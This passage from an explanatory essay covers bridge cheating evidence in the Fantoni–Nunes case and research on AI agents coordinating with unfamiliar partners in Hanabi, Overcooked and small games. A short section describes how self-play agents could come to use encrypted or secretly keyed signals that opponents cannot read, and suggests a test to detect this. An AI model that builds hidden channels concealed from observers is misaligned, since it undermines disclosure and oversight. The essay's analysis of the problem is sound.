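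The European Bridge League then asked statisticians to examine the evidence. One of them, Nicholas Hammond, reviewed 112 leads from all 13 matches. He dropped the part of the rule about single cards because there were too few examples to test it.

| Orientation of the lead | Unseen ace, king or queen | None |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 42 | 5 |
| Horizontal | 3 | 62 |

Hammond compared this with drawing 47 balls from an urn that holds 45 blue and 67 red ones. The probability of drawing exactly 42 blue balls is

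C(45, 42) × C(67, 5) / C(112, 47)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. It comes to about 1 in 675 billion billion.

The players' experts objected, among other things, that a hypothesis will always fit the data that suggested it, and they produced another code that they said fitted the same leads. Greg Lawler, a statistician for the league, had estimated that even if people had tried a million codes, the chance that any of them would fit as well as Woolsey's was less than 1 in 100 million.

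A better answer was to check matches that Mevius had not studied, which contained 59 leads after exclusions. All 27 vertical cards came from suits with an unseen high honour, and none of the 32 horizontal cards did. If orientation were unrelated to the cards, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in C(59, 27), or about 1 in 48 million billion.

Marjolaine Viret, another of the players' experts, objected that the league's experts had confused the chance of seeing such a pattern if the players were innocent with the chance that the players were innocent, given the pattern. To get from the first to the second, a panel also has to consider the rest of the evidence. The players also argued that the league had forced diagonal cards into the vertical and horizontal groups or left them out.

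In 2016 the league's disciplinary committee relied on matches other than those that had suggested the code. It banned Fantoni and Nunes from playing together in its events for life and from playing individually for five years, and they appealed.

Both sides accepted that the league had to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". The Court of Arbitration for Sport describes this standard as higher than a balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It requires more certainty when the accusation is more serious. The majority held that the league had to prove the pair used the particular prearranged code the league had described.

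It decided in January 2018 that the league had not done so. Of the 112 leads, at least 15 lay between 20 and 70 degrees, where their meaning would have been unclear to a partner, and eight others broke the rule. The majority also thought the code fitted badly with the pair's legal system of leads, which treated the jack as a high honour. The players' bridge expert had studied more than 50 hands and identified five that the pair would have played differently if they had had the information. The league's bridge expert had reviewed only eight to ten. Two of the league's statisticians added to the doubts by saying there might be more to the code than anyone had found.

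The court set the bans aside but said this did not mean that the players were innocent of any wrongdoing.

The objections based on imperfect signals seem to be a weak answer to the statistics. Even if all 15 diagonal leads count as failures, along with the eight that broke the rule, 89 of the 112 leads were successes, a result that fair coin tosses would produce less than once in a billion attempts. A code with some errors can also be useful to a partner. The hands that the pair played against the supposed information are harder to explain, although players might sometimes ignore a signal to avoid detection, as the league suggested. The majority also doubted the underlying data, on which any probability calculation depends.

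The revised laws make a charge like this easier to bring. Law 89, which the English Bridge Union (2024) described as new, allows statistical analysis as evidence. A significant correlation between a player's behaviour and their cards may be grounds for finding wrongdoing, whatever the partner did with the information. This would answer the argument that the partner sometimes played contrary to the code, but a panel could still reject the data. The WBF may have had the Fantoni–Nunes decision in mind, though its announcement does not mention the case.

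The WBF has also tried to leave players fewer ways to signal. In its commentary, it responded to the cheating discovered in 2015 by asking for uniform procedures at the table. The 2017 laws require cards with symmetrical backs, since a single logo can show which way up a card is. Players must also mix their cards before returning them to the board, the holder that carries the hands to the next table, so that nobody can learn anything from their order.

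### What an AI pair would have to disclose

Two copies of a bidding program can't signal through posture or the way they place a card unless someone gives them the means. But the duty of disclosure would be hard to meet with a program that learned to bid through self-play. Both copies choose and interpret bids using the same policy, which doesn't come with a list of agreements to show the opponents.

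Programs that bid by written rules can attach an explanation to each rule. The GIB robots on the website Bridge Base Online, for example, have long shown what each bid means, such as a range of points and a minimum length in a suit. These descriptions can be wrong when the program simulates possible deals to choose its bid and departs from the written rule.

The laws were written for human players, so what they would require of a self-taught pair is an inference. Handing over the neural network would disclose everything, but nobody could read it at the table. A more useful explanation would describe the hands on which the program makes the bid. If h is a hand and b is a bid, Bayes' rule gives:

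P(h | b) = P(b | h) P(h) / P(b)

P(h) is the chance of the hand given the cards already known, P(b | h) is how often the program makes the bid with that hand, and P(b) is how often it makes the bid overall. A computer can estimate the result by dealing random hands and keeping those with which the program would have made the same bid. Suppose 4,000 hands remain and 3,800 of them have at least six hearts. "Six or more hearts" would be a fair summary, but it would leave out one hand in 20. If partner's policy takes these exceptions into account, the opponents should hear about them too.

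The same reasoning applies to psychic bids. A program might learn to make a false bid on 3% of suitable hands. A human partner might be as surprised as the opponents, but a copy of the program has trained with these bids and allows for them when it responds. The false bids are then part of the partnership's methods, so the pair would have to disclose how often they occur.

Self-play might also produce encrypted signals unintentionally. When the opponents are copies of the same program, they learn to interpret any code that depends only on public information. They can't see hidden cards, so training may favour signals that use one as a key. Researchers could test whether the program signals the same holding differently when a fact known only to the partners changes. If it does, opponents who are given a description that averages over both cases would not learn the method.

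Partners could also try to get a key from outside the deal, such as the shared hidden coin described in an earlier section. Two programs could start from the same secret random number. In the discussion started by DinDIP, one player proposed that people use the number of tricks they had won that day, and saw nothing in the laws against it. Others replied that this amounted to concealing an agreement and that opponents would be entitled to know the number.

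The laws don't mention shared random numbers, but they probably rule them out. Under Law 40, the information that partners convey through their agreements must arise from the calls, plays and conditions of the current deal, and a random number chosen beforehand is none of these. If the number decides what a bid means, it also seems to be part of the agreement, so the pair would have to disclose it and lose the benefit of keeping it secret. Each partner could presumably still randomise separately, as long as the opponents knew how often each choice occurred. A pair that wanted shared randomness hidden from the opponents would have to get it from the cards they were dealt, and defenders can't do that either where regulators ban encrypted signals.

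## What happens when partners hold different conventions

Two copies of a self-taught bidding program share all their agreements, even if neither can explain them to the opponents. If one copy is instead paired with a program from another training run, the two may use the same bid to mean different things.

### How separate training runs arrive at different codes

In the game with ten identical levers, self-play settles on one lever through a feedback loop. If both copies pull lever i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, pulling that lever earns p<sub>i</sub> points on average. The lever that the copies pull most often at the start therefore earns the most, and training makes them pull it even more often. Which lever this is depends on random numbers at the start of the run.

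Hu and colleagues also tried a version in which one of the ten levers gives only 0.9 points. Two strangers who choose at random among the nine levers that give 1 point will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out, and if both choose it for that reason, they score 0.9. In self-play, if the copies start by pulling all the levers equally often, the 0.9 lever yields 0.09 points on average and each of the others yields 0.1, so the agents learn to avoid the one lever that would work with a stranger. Over 30 runs, self-play agents learned to score 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

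Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable in the same way. Let φ be a relabelling of the colours, such as swapping red and blue, and let φ(π) be the policy π with that swap made throughout. Then:

J(φ(π), φ(π)) = J(π, π)

Self-play does not favour either π or φ(π), the same policy with the colours relabelled, because each scores the same with its own copy. But J(π, φ(π)), the score when one plays with the other, can be far lower. Suppose π uses a red hint to mean "discard your oldest card", while φ(π) uses a blue hint for this and may use a red hint to mean something else. Five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, and agents can also differ in ways unrelated to colour.

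These differences explain why the twelve agents in the opening section averaged 23.97 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, the first agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". A pair can easily lose a life through a misreading like this. Leaving out the worst of the twelve agents raised the cross-play average only to 3.02, so the low average was not caused by one bad agent.

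Hu and colleagues trained another twelve agents to also predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. This encouraged the agents to rely on what they knew about their cards. Their self-play average was 24.09, almost the same as before, but their cross-play average was 17.65. The two methods differed by 0.12 points in self-play and 15 points in cross-play, so a designer who looked only at self-play would have missed the larger difference.

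A third player makes agreement harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports three-player results for agents trained with Other-Play, a method designed to reduce arbitrary choices. These agents averaged 23.98 when playing with copies of themselves and 17.36 in teams of three separately trained agents. Mixed teams did better when two of the three players were copies of the same agent.

### How a partnership gets stuck with a poor convention

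Two partners who share a convention can also do badly because a better one was available. Suppose each chooses a or b. Each scores 1 if both choose a, 2 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. If they are used to choosing a, a player who switches alone lowers both scores from 1 to 0. Both choosing a is therefore an equilibrium, although both would gain by switching together.

If North thinks South will choose b with probability q, choosing a earns 1 − q on average and choosing b earns 2q. North should switch only if q is more than 1/3. Self-play does not remove this barrier, even though it changes both copies at once. If both choose b with probability q, their average score is:

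(1 − q)<sup>2</sup> + 2q<sup>2</sup>

The score is 0.72 at q = 0.2 and 0.67 at q = 0.3. A learner that starts at 0.2 and improves by small steps will move towards a, because every step towards b lowers the score until q passes 1/3.

*Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) gives an example of a bridge convention that changed. An opening bid of two hearts once showed a very strong hand with hearts. It now usually shows a weak hand with many hearts. Such hands come up more often, and the bid takes bidding space from the opponents. A pair gains from the new meaning only if both partners adopt it. If North alone adopts it, South will expect a very strong hand and may bid far too high.

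Their method, joint policy search, looks for changes that help only when both partners make them. It adds up the effects of the changes at each decision. Each effect is the chance of reaching that decision under the new policies, multiplied by the gain from the new move if everyone afterwards followed the old policies. In the example with a and b, treat North as choosing first, though South can't see the choice:

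- North's switch to b changes the score from 1 to 0 if South still chooses a, an effect of −1.
- South's switch to b then changes the score from 0 to 2, an effect of +2.

The total is +1, which equals the improvement from 1 to 2. A method that evaluated North's switch alone would reject it. Joint policy search tries combinations of changes and keeps the one with the best total, without re-evaluating the whole game each time.

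Tian and colleagues tested joint search on a game in which one player sends a number as a string of yes-or-no signals and the other has to name the number. A standard poker algorithm, which improves one player at a time, found codes that worked in 85% to 89% of cases. The partners agreed on the meaning of some strings but not others. Joint search raised the success rate to 100%. It did less well in a two-suit model of bridge bidding. In the largest version, it raised the average score from 2.60 to 2.74, below the best known score of 2.89.

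Tian and colleagues started with a neural network that had learned real bridge bidding through self-play. During further training, the program searched in a small share of games for better combinations of a player's bid and the partner's next bid. They measured the result in International Match Points (IMPs), which are calculated from the difference in score when two teams play the same deal in opposite seats. A gain of 0.1 IMPs per board is notable in computer bridge, and about 1.5 IMPs per board separates a top professional team from advanced amateurs.

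Against ten separately trained programs, the network gained 0.27 IMPs per board after more training without search, 0.37 with a search over one partner's bids, and 0.66 with a joint search over both partners' bids. The 0.66 came from searching in 5% of games, the best of three settings. At 1%, the joint search gained 0.47, and its advantage over the one-partner search was within the margin of error. The experiment therefore supports changing both partners' bids, but less firmly than the best result suggests.

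The final program beat WBridge5, which has won several computer bridge championships, by 0.63 IMPs per board over 1,000 games, with a standard error of 0.22. The contest covered only the bidding, and a solver that could see all four hands calculated how many tricks each side would take. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that WBridge5, by contrast, bids for real play.

### Bridge tests that leave out unfamiliar partners

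In all these matches, each program partnered a copy of itself. The ten separately trained programs served only as opponents, so the scores show that joint search found better agreements but not whether anyone else could use them. Programs that improve their private agreements may even become worse partners for others.

More recent tests have the same limitation. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and improve game-playing programs in five separate runs. They tested the programs at bridge against WBridge5, always giving North and South the same program. With one search budget, the program from one run won 37% of boards and lost by an average of 439 points, while the program from another won none and lost by an average of 5,482 because it kept bidding for contracts it could not make.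 The tests do not show how these two programs would perform as partners.

To measure this, researchers would only need to also pair programs from different runs as partners and have them play the same deals against the same opponents. They could then calculate the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, as they already do in Hanabi.

### Language models in the Cat and Dog game

A language model can play a game after reading the rules, without thousands of rounds of self-play. It can also reason in words about what a stranger is likely to do, so it might avoid arbitrary codes. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a set of small games, using prompts that explained cross-play and asked the models to do well in it.

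The main example is Cat and Dog, a game from *Off-Belief Learning* in which Alice and Bob share a score. A wall separates them. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or take 1 point and end the game. If the game continues, Bob names the animal or takes 0.5 points without guessing. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

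| What Alice does | What Bob does | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with the light | Reads the signal correctly | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Misreads the signal | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he can see | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |

"Light on" can mean "cat" or "dog", and either code earns 10 points if the players share it. Let r be the probability that they do. If Bob guesses, a signal earns an average of 10r − 10(1 − r), or 20r − 10. This is better than the safe 5 points only if r is more than 3/4. For strangers with no reason to prefer either code, r is 1/2 and the average is 0, so Alice should remove the wall. If she signals anyway, Bob should decline to guess unless r is more than 0.525.

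Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost 10 points in one game by using opposite codes. As Alice, Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and noted that removing the wall was safe. It still tried for the 10 points, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean "cat". As Bob, GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean "dog", calling this the "natural convention" because a light is an active warning. It did not consider declining to guess.

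Gemini used the same code consistently, so it could coordinate with itself, but most other models could not. Hayler and colleagues asked each model for its move 100 times in the same position. Three models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, which gives Bob no information about the animal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, generally played the best policy for strangers, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess as Bob when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has about a trillion parameters, around 70 times as many as Qwen3-14B.

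Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This would help a model that always found the same code natural, but it made the results worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases. It now did so in about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It played as though it shared a code with its copy, even though it had no consistent code.

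### Programs that language models write

In another test, each model wrote a program that could play both roles. A single program can easily use the same conventions in both roles, so these programs scored well in self-play. The table shows their average scores with other partners.

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
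| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

The middle column rests on only three pairs of programs per model, so the negative scores for Claude and DeepSeek may be largely due to chance. The last column is more informative and illustrates that a consistent code is useful only to partners who share it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were both consistent from one program to the next, but they had the lowest scores with other models' programs.

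Many of the programs used the order of the words to choose a code. Some matched "cat", the first word, with "light on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "light off". The order could also change with the language of the rules, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically.

The labels on actions and cards can help partners coordinate when they suggest only one convention. In the small card game Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player can choose B for a safe 8 points or try to earn 10 by using A and C to signal which of two cards they hold. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points because most matched A with card 1 and C with card 2. An agent that ignored the labels would have had to settle for 8.

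But labels can also compete with other reasons for choosing an option. Hayler and colleagues built a game in which one lever paid 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Two agents could sensibly coordinate on either lever. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the higher payment.

### Newer models and more reasoning

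Hayler and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. For three newer models, they recorded how often Alice removed the wall in Cat and Dog:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, Claude Opus 5 by far the most. However, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning seemed to hurt some smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it. A model that reasons for longer may find more reasons to think its own convention is the natural one.

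Gemini improved between versions. In a later experiment with four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice in every game with every partner, which is possible only if it always removed the wall. Each pairing played only five games, but this is a clear change from Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to signal.

### A shared rule against arbitrary conventions

Independent developers can't agree in advance on a code for every game their agents might play, but they could agree on a general principle. Hayler and colleagues wrote one, called a coordination-friendly definition, and added it to the agents' prompts. Under this definition, an agent must avoid any policy that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent has to check whether an equivalent signalling code would work equally well, and whether the players could swap the roles the policy assigns them.

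In the Cat and Dog experiment with four models, the average score over all 16 pairings was about 3.3 without the principle and about 4.3 when the prompts instead included examples of good coordination in three other games. With the principle, every pair scored 5 in every game. For programs written by different models, the principle raised the average from −0.51 to 4.46.

Cat and Dog suits this principle unusually well because Alice can make the game safe without Bob's cooperation. She can remove the wall, and then Bob only has to name the animal in front of him. If only Bob follows the principle and Alice sends a signal, he will decline to guess and they will get 0.5 points. In games without a move like removing the wall, one careful partner may achieve very little.

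The principle also made agents miss good opportunities to coordinate. In a ten-round version of the game, Alice and Bob can develop a code as they play. If Alice shows a square for "blue" in the first round and Bob guesses, they both learn from the score whether he read the square as she meant it, so they can share a code from then on. A correct first guess leads to 100 points, and a wrong one to −10 + 9 × 10 = 80. Taking the safe option in every round gives 50.

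Paired with copies of themselves in this game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 without the principle. With it, both scored exactly 50. Even a pair that guessed wrong in the first round could have done much better. Under the principle, players check whether another code would have worked as well, and after the first round one still would have. But by then the partners have a precedent, which in Lewis's account makes it reasonable to follow one arbitrary code rather than another.

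The drop in score was smaller but still clear in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the labels had already led the models to a shared code. The average for programs by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points earned by playing safe. In a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, the principle did not raise the scores. In a common failure, the player receiving a hint interpreted it by a human convention, that players hint only at cards they want played eventually, but the player giving the hint had not followed that convention.

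Hayler and colleagues also had a program rewrite the principle repeatedly and keep the versions that worked best. The result was a much shorter instruction to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several interpretations by the partner. It worked better than the original for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains when different models played together, but it did not improve scores in the reduced Hanabi either.

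Hayler and colleagues think it is better to be too cautious than too confident in a convention. This is sensible when a misread signal would do great harm and the partners meet only once. It is harder to defend for partners who will play many rounds, since one early mistake may do much less harm than never developing a shared convention.

### Language models in longer games

Larger tests have mostly paired each model with itself. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models at full Hanabi in teams of two to five separate copies of the same model. Each team played ten games, with partial scoring. The best models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. Models without extended reasoning generally scored below 10.

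The scores depended on how much help the models had tracking the cards. In one version, a program listed every colour and rank that each card might still be. In another, the models had to work this out and keep their own notes. The four models that Ramesh and colleagues tested in both versions scored between 1.2 and 3.7 points lower when they had to do this themselves. Some failures in Hanabi are therefore errors of memory or deduction, which would occur even with a perfectly familiar partner.

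Ramesh and colleagues ran one cross-play test, using the version with notes. When each model played with copies of itself, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-minis scored between the two. Even in teams of five, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

This result is much better than the collapse Hu and colleagues saw among self-play agents. One possible reason is that language models learn about Hanabi from the same kinds of human writing, while each self-play agent invents its own code. But the test covered only two models, and one was clearly stronger. The stronger player may have added more points through skill than the team lost through misunderstandings. A test with two equally strong models would separate these effects better, because any drop in the mixed team's score would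 then come from the change of partner.

Even partners who can talk freely may work together poorly. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on solving mazes alone and in pairs. Many models that did well alone did worse when they worked with an identical copy. The drop was especially severe for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Conventions for scarce signals can't fully explain this, since the partners could discuss the task in words.

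When two different models worked together on a maze, the result depended heavily on which one started the conversation. Davidson and colleagues used this in a method they call relay inference, in which a stronger model handles the first steps and a weaker one continues. This greatly improved the weaker models' results. The opening messages may set a way of working that the weaker model can follow, or the stronger model may simply have solved part of the maze.

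## How agents are trained for partners they have not met

A developer can give a language model a written principle against arbitrary conventions, but an agent that learns from its scores has to learn to avoid them through training. Researchers have tried changing the partners such an agent trains with and what it assumes about them. Some methods need only the rules of the game, while others also need records of people playing it.

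### Other-Play

Self-play looks for the policy that scores best with its own copy:

max<sub>π</sub> J(π<sup>1</sup>, π<sup>2</sup>)

Here π<sup>1</sup> and π<sup>2</sup> are the policy's instructions for the first and second player. In Other-Play, Hu and colleagues relabel the second player at random:

max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>φ∼Φ</sub> J(π<sup>1</sup>, φ(π<sup>2</sup>))

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave its rules and scores unchanged, and E is the average over them. A code that works only when both players use the same labels now scores low in training, as it would with a stranger.

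In the lever game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, the nine are interchangeable, so Φ contains every way of reordering them. Suppose a policy pulls one of the nine with total probability p, and the 0.9 lever otherwise. If both players pull one of the nine, the random relabelling means that they match only one time in nine. The average score is therefore:

p<sup>2</sup>/9 + 0.9(1 − p)<sup>2</sup>

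This is 0.11 at p = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 0. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with Other-Play settled on the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

To use the method, a programmer supplies the symmetries, and each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. In Hanabi, one agent may see red cards where the other sees blue ones, and the program translates between them. The rest of the self-play algorithm stays the same. Hayler and colleagues used the same relabelling in one of their tests of language models, where each player sees the levers in a different random order, so the players can't coordinate by choosing "lever 1".

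Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 for agents that also learned to predict whether their cards were playable. Self-play scores stayed at about 24. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with each other, but those with larger networks found more varied strategies and coordinated less well.

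Some conventions survive relabelling. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and training did not penalise this rule because reordering the colours doesn't change it. A batch of agents can also share a habit that outsiders lack. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that Other-Play agents consistently came to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. They averaged 22.81 with an agent that also used rank hints this way, but only 4.05 with one that used colour hints instead.

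*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example. Two players choose between two identical levers, see each other's choice and then choose again, losing a point whenever they fail to match. If they match in the first round, they could both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule is optimal under Other-Play, because neither depends on how the levers are labelled. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they will not match in the second round. If players who miss in the first round then choose at random, two players with the same rule match in the second round three times in four overall, compared with one time in four for players with different rules.

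Other-Play also does not help when the programmer knows of no symmetries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that it may then reduce to self-play.

Most tests don't cover the differences that would arise if independent developers wrote their own versions of the training program. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tests such differences for the Other-Play method in a game called Yokai, using 22 versions of the program that vary in details such as network design and learning schedule. The researchers excluded half of the versions because they played too badly even with their own copies. In the other half, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions.

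### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning changes what an agent infers from its partner's past moves. It starts with a fixed policy π<sub>0</sub>, usually one that picks moves at random, and trains a new policy π<sub>1</sub>. For every move a and history τ, it estimates:

Q(a | τ) = the average score from making move a, if π<sub>0</sub> made all the past moves and π<sub>1</sub> makes all the later ones

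π<sub>1</sub> favours the moves with the highest Q. A player who gives hints at random is no more likely to point at a playable card than at any other. An agent that treats past hints as random therefore learns only their literal content, and this is level 1.

In the Cat and Dog game, a level 1 Bob who sees the light on assumes that Alice turned it on at random, so he declines to guess. Alice expects this, but she also expects him to name the animal correctly if he can see it, so she removes the wall for a safe 5 points.

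Counting only the past moves as random matters. An older approach trains each level to play best with a partner from the level below, so level 1 learns to play with a fully random partner. A random Bob would often guess wrong even with the animal in view, so removing the wall would lose almost 5 points on average, and Alice does best to end the game for 1 point. At higher levels, this approach went straight to arbitrary light codes without finding the safe 5 points.

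For level 2, the level 1 policy takes the place of π<sub>0</sub>. Suppose that a Hanabi player learns at the start of a game that one of their cards is green, and can see no other green cards. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so at level 1 the chance that the card is playable is 30%. But a level 1 partner gives hints that help. Suppose it would give this hint 60% of the time if the card were a 1, and 10% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the card is playable is then:

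0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

A level 2 player can therefore reasonably play the card without knowing its rank. A level 3 player interprets moves as if a level 2 player had made them, and so on. Conventions formed this way follow from what was useful at the level below, so they are less likely to vary between training runs.

Because π<sub>0</sub> plays randomly, it seldom reaches the positions that good players reach, so *Off-Belief Learning* resamples the hidden cards instead of having π<sub>0</sub> play the first part of every training game. A neural network learns from π<sub>0</sub>'s games to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen. At each turn, the training program draws a new hand from these predictions, makes the agent's move with it, simulates the partner's reply, and uses the result to improve its estimate of Q. The game then continues with the actual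 cards.

*Off-Belief Learning* proves that for a given π<sub>0</sub>, and a given amount of randomness in choosing between moves, there is only one possible π<sub>1</sub>. Two developers who never communicate should therefore end up with the same policy if both train it well. The two-player Hanabi scores largely bear this out:

| Agent | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With a clone of human play |
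|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows that two players can score almost 21 points in Hanabi by taking hints at face value. It knew the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards it played. The later levels gained more than 3 points when playing with their own copies and lost very little when they changed partners. They also did better with the human clone, although most of that improvement came at level 2.

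Off-belief learning has trouble when players move at the same time. If two partners each choose a or b at once, and only once, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so it works like self-play and can settle on either. Treating one player as moving first gives a unique answer, but the answer may depend on who goes first. Small training errors can also grow from level to level. In Cat and Dog, separate training runs began to differ at the higher levels.

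Off-belief agents also don't adapt to a partner during a game, which people often do, and they may never learn some human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal counted how often players played a card right after a colour hint about a different card, as happens in a finesse. People did this in 2.64% of their plays, and level 5 agents in 0.28%. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents trained by a method that builds every level from a fixed starting policy may be unable to express such a hint.

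### Fictitious co-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a method called fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, letting each form its own arbitrary habits, and saved each one at three points: before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. These 32 training runs produced 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. The researchers then trained another agent to play well with all 96.

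They then froze the pool and trained a new agent to do well with its members. If π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>K</sub> are the K partners in the pool, the aim is:

max<sub>π</sub> (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> J(π, π<sub>k</sub>)

Since the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. It can do this within a game if it remembers what the partner has done. For example, if the agent and its partner are cooks who meet in a narrow passage, and the partner keeps to the left, the agent can take the other side.

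Strouse and colleagues tested this in five *Overcooked* kitchens by counting the soups that each pair delivered per game:

| Partner | Full pool | Pool without the earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with the earlier versions helped a lot, even when the agent played with skilled partners. An agent that has trained only with experts may wait for help that a weaker partner never gives. Adding partners with different network designs to the full pool did not improve the results. The agent also did better with the human proxy than an agent trained with a cloned human player, but the cloning used only five human games per kitchen.

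An agent can score well on average across a pool of partners and still fail with some of them. A policy that scores 20 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth averages 18, so training for the highest average would favor it over a policy that scores 17 with everyone. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this problem cooperative incompatibility. Their method measures how well the policies in a growing pool work together and trains each new policy with more weight on partners that are hard to work with. In *Overcooked*, it did better than earlier methods with unfamiliar agents and with a human proxy.

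A good pool of training partners is harder to build in Hanabi. A few dozen training runs can cover only a small part of the codes that partners might use, and may not produce any that resemble a human convention.

### Training with a cloned human player

If the future partners are people, a developer can start from records of human games. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the move a person made in each position. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website Board Game Arena. The network chose the same move as the person 63.6% of the time. It averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 15.88 in the human games, partly because it always chose the most likely move and so avoided many of the mistakes people make occasionally.

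The next step is to train a best response to the clone:

max<sub>π</sub> J(π, π<sub>clone</sub>)

A best response to the clone would be the ideal policy if the clone perfectly copied the people the agent will meet. But the clone was trained only on positions from human games, so its response to a strange hint may help by chance. Training will then reward the hint, even though it might only confuse a person. Hu, Wu and colleagues' best response averaged 23.19 with the clone. Because the clone was a mediocre player, they took this high score as a sign that the agent was exploiting the clone's quirks.

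A penalty for moves that people seldom make reduces this risk. The method they built on, piKL, is equivalent to choosing the policy π that maximises:

Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | τ) Q(τ, a) − λ D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>clone</sub>)

Q(τ, a) is the estimated score after move a. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | τ) log[π(a | τ) / π<sub>clone</sub>(a | τ)], which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π moves away from human play. The solution is:

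π(a | τ) ∝ π<sub>clone</sub>(a | τ) × exp(Q(τ, a)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth one point more. With λ = 10, the agent plays B 11% of the time, about as often as people do. With λ = 1, it plays B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.1, it almost always plays B.

Hu, Wu and colleagues used this idea three times. They first used search to generate 250,000 games by players stronger than the clone but still similar to it, with several values of λ to represent different levels of skill. A network trained on these games averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 with its own copy, depending on λ. They then trained a best response to this network, choosing the move with the highest value of:

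Q(τ, a) + 0.1 × log π<sub>clone</sub>(τ, a)

Under this rule, a move that people make once in 1,000 times has to be worth about 0.62 points more than one they make half the time. Finally, the agent searched ahead during actual games, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in positions it had never seen in training.

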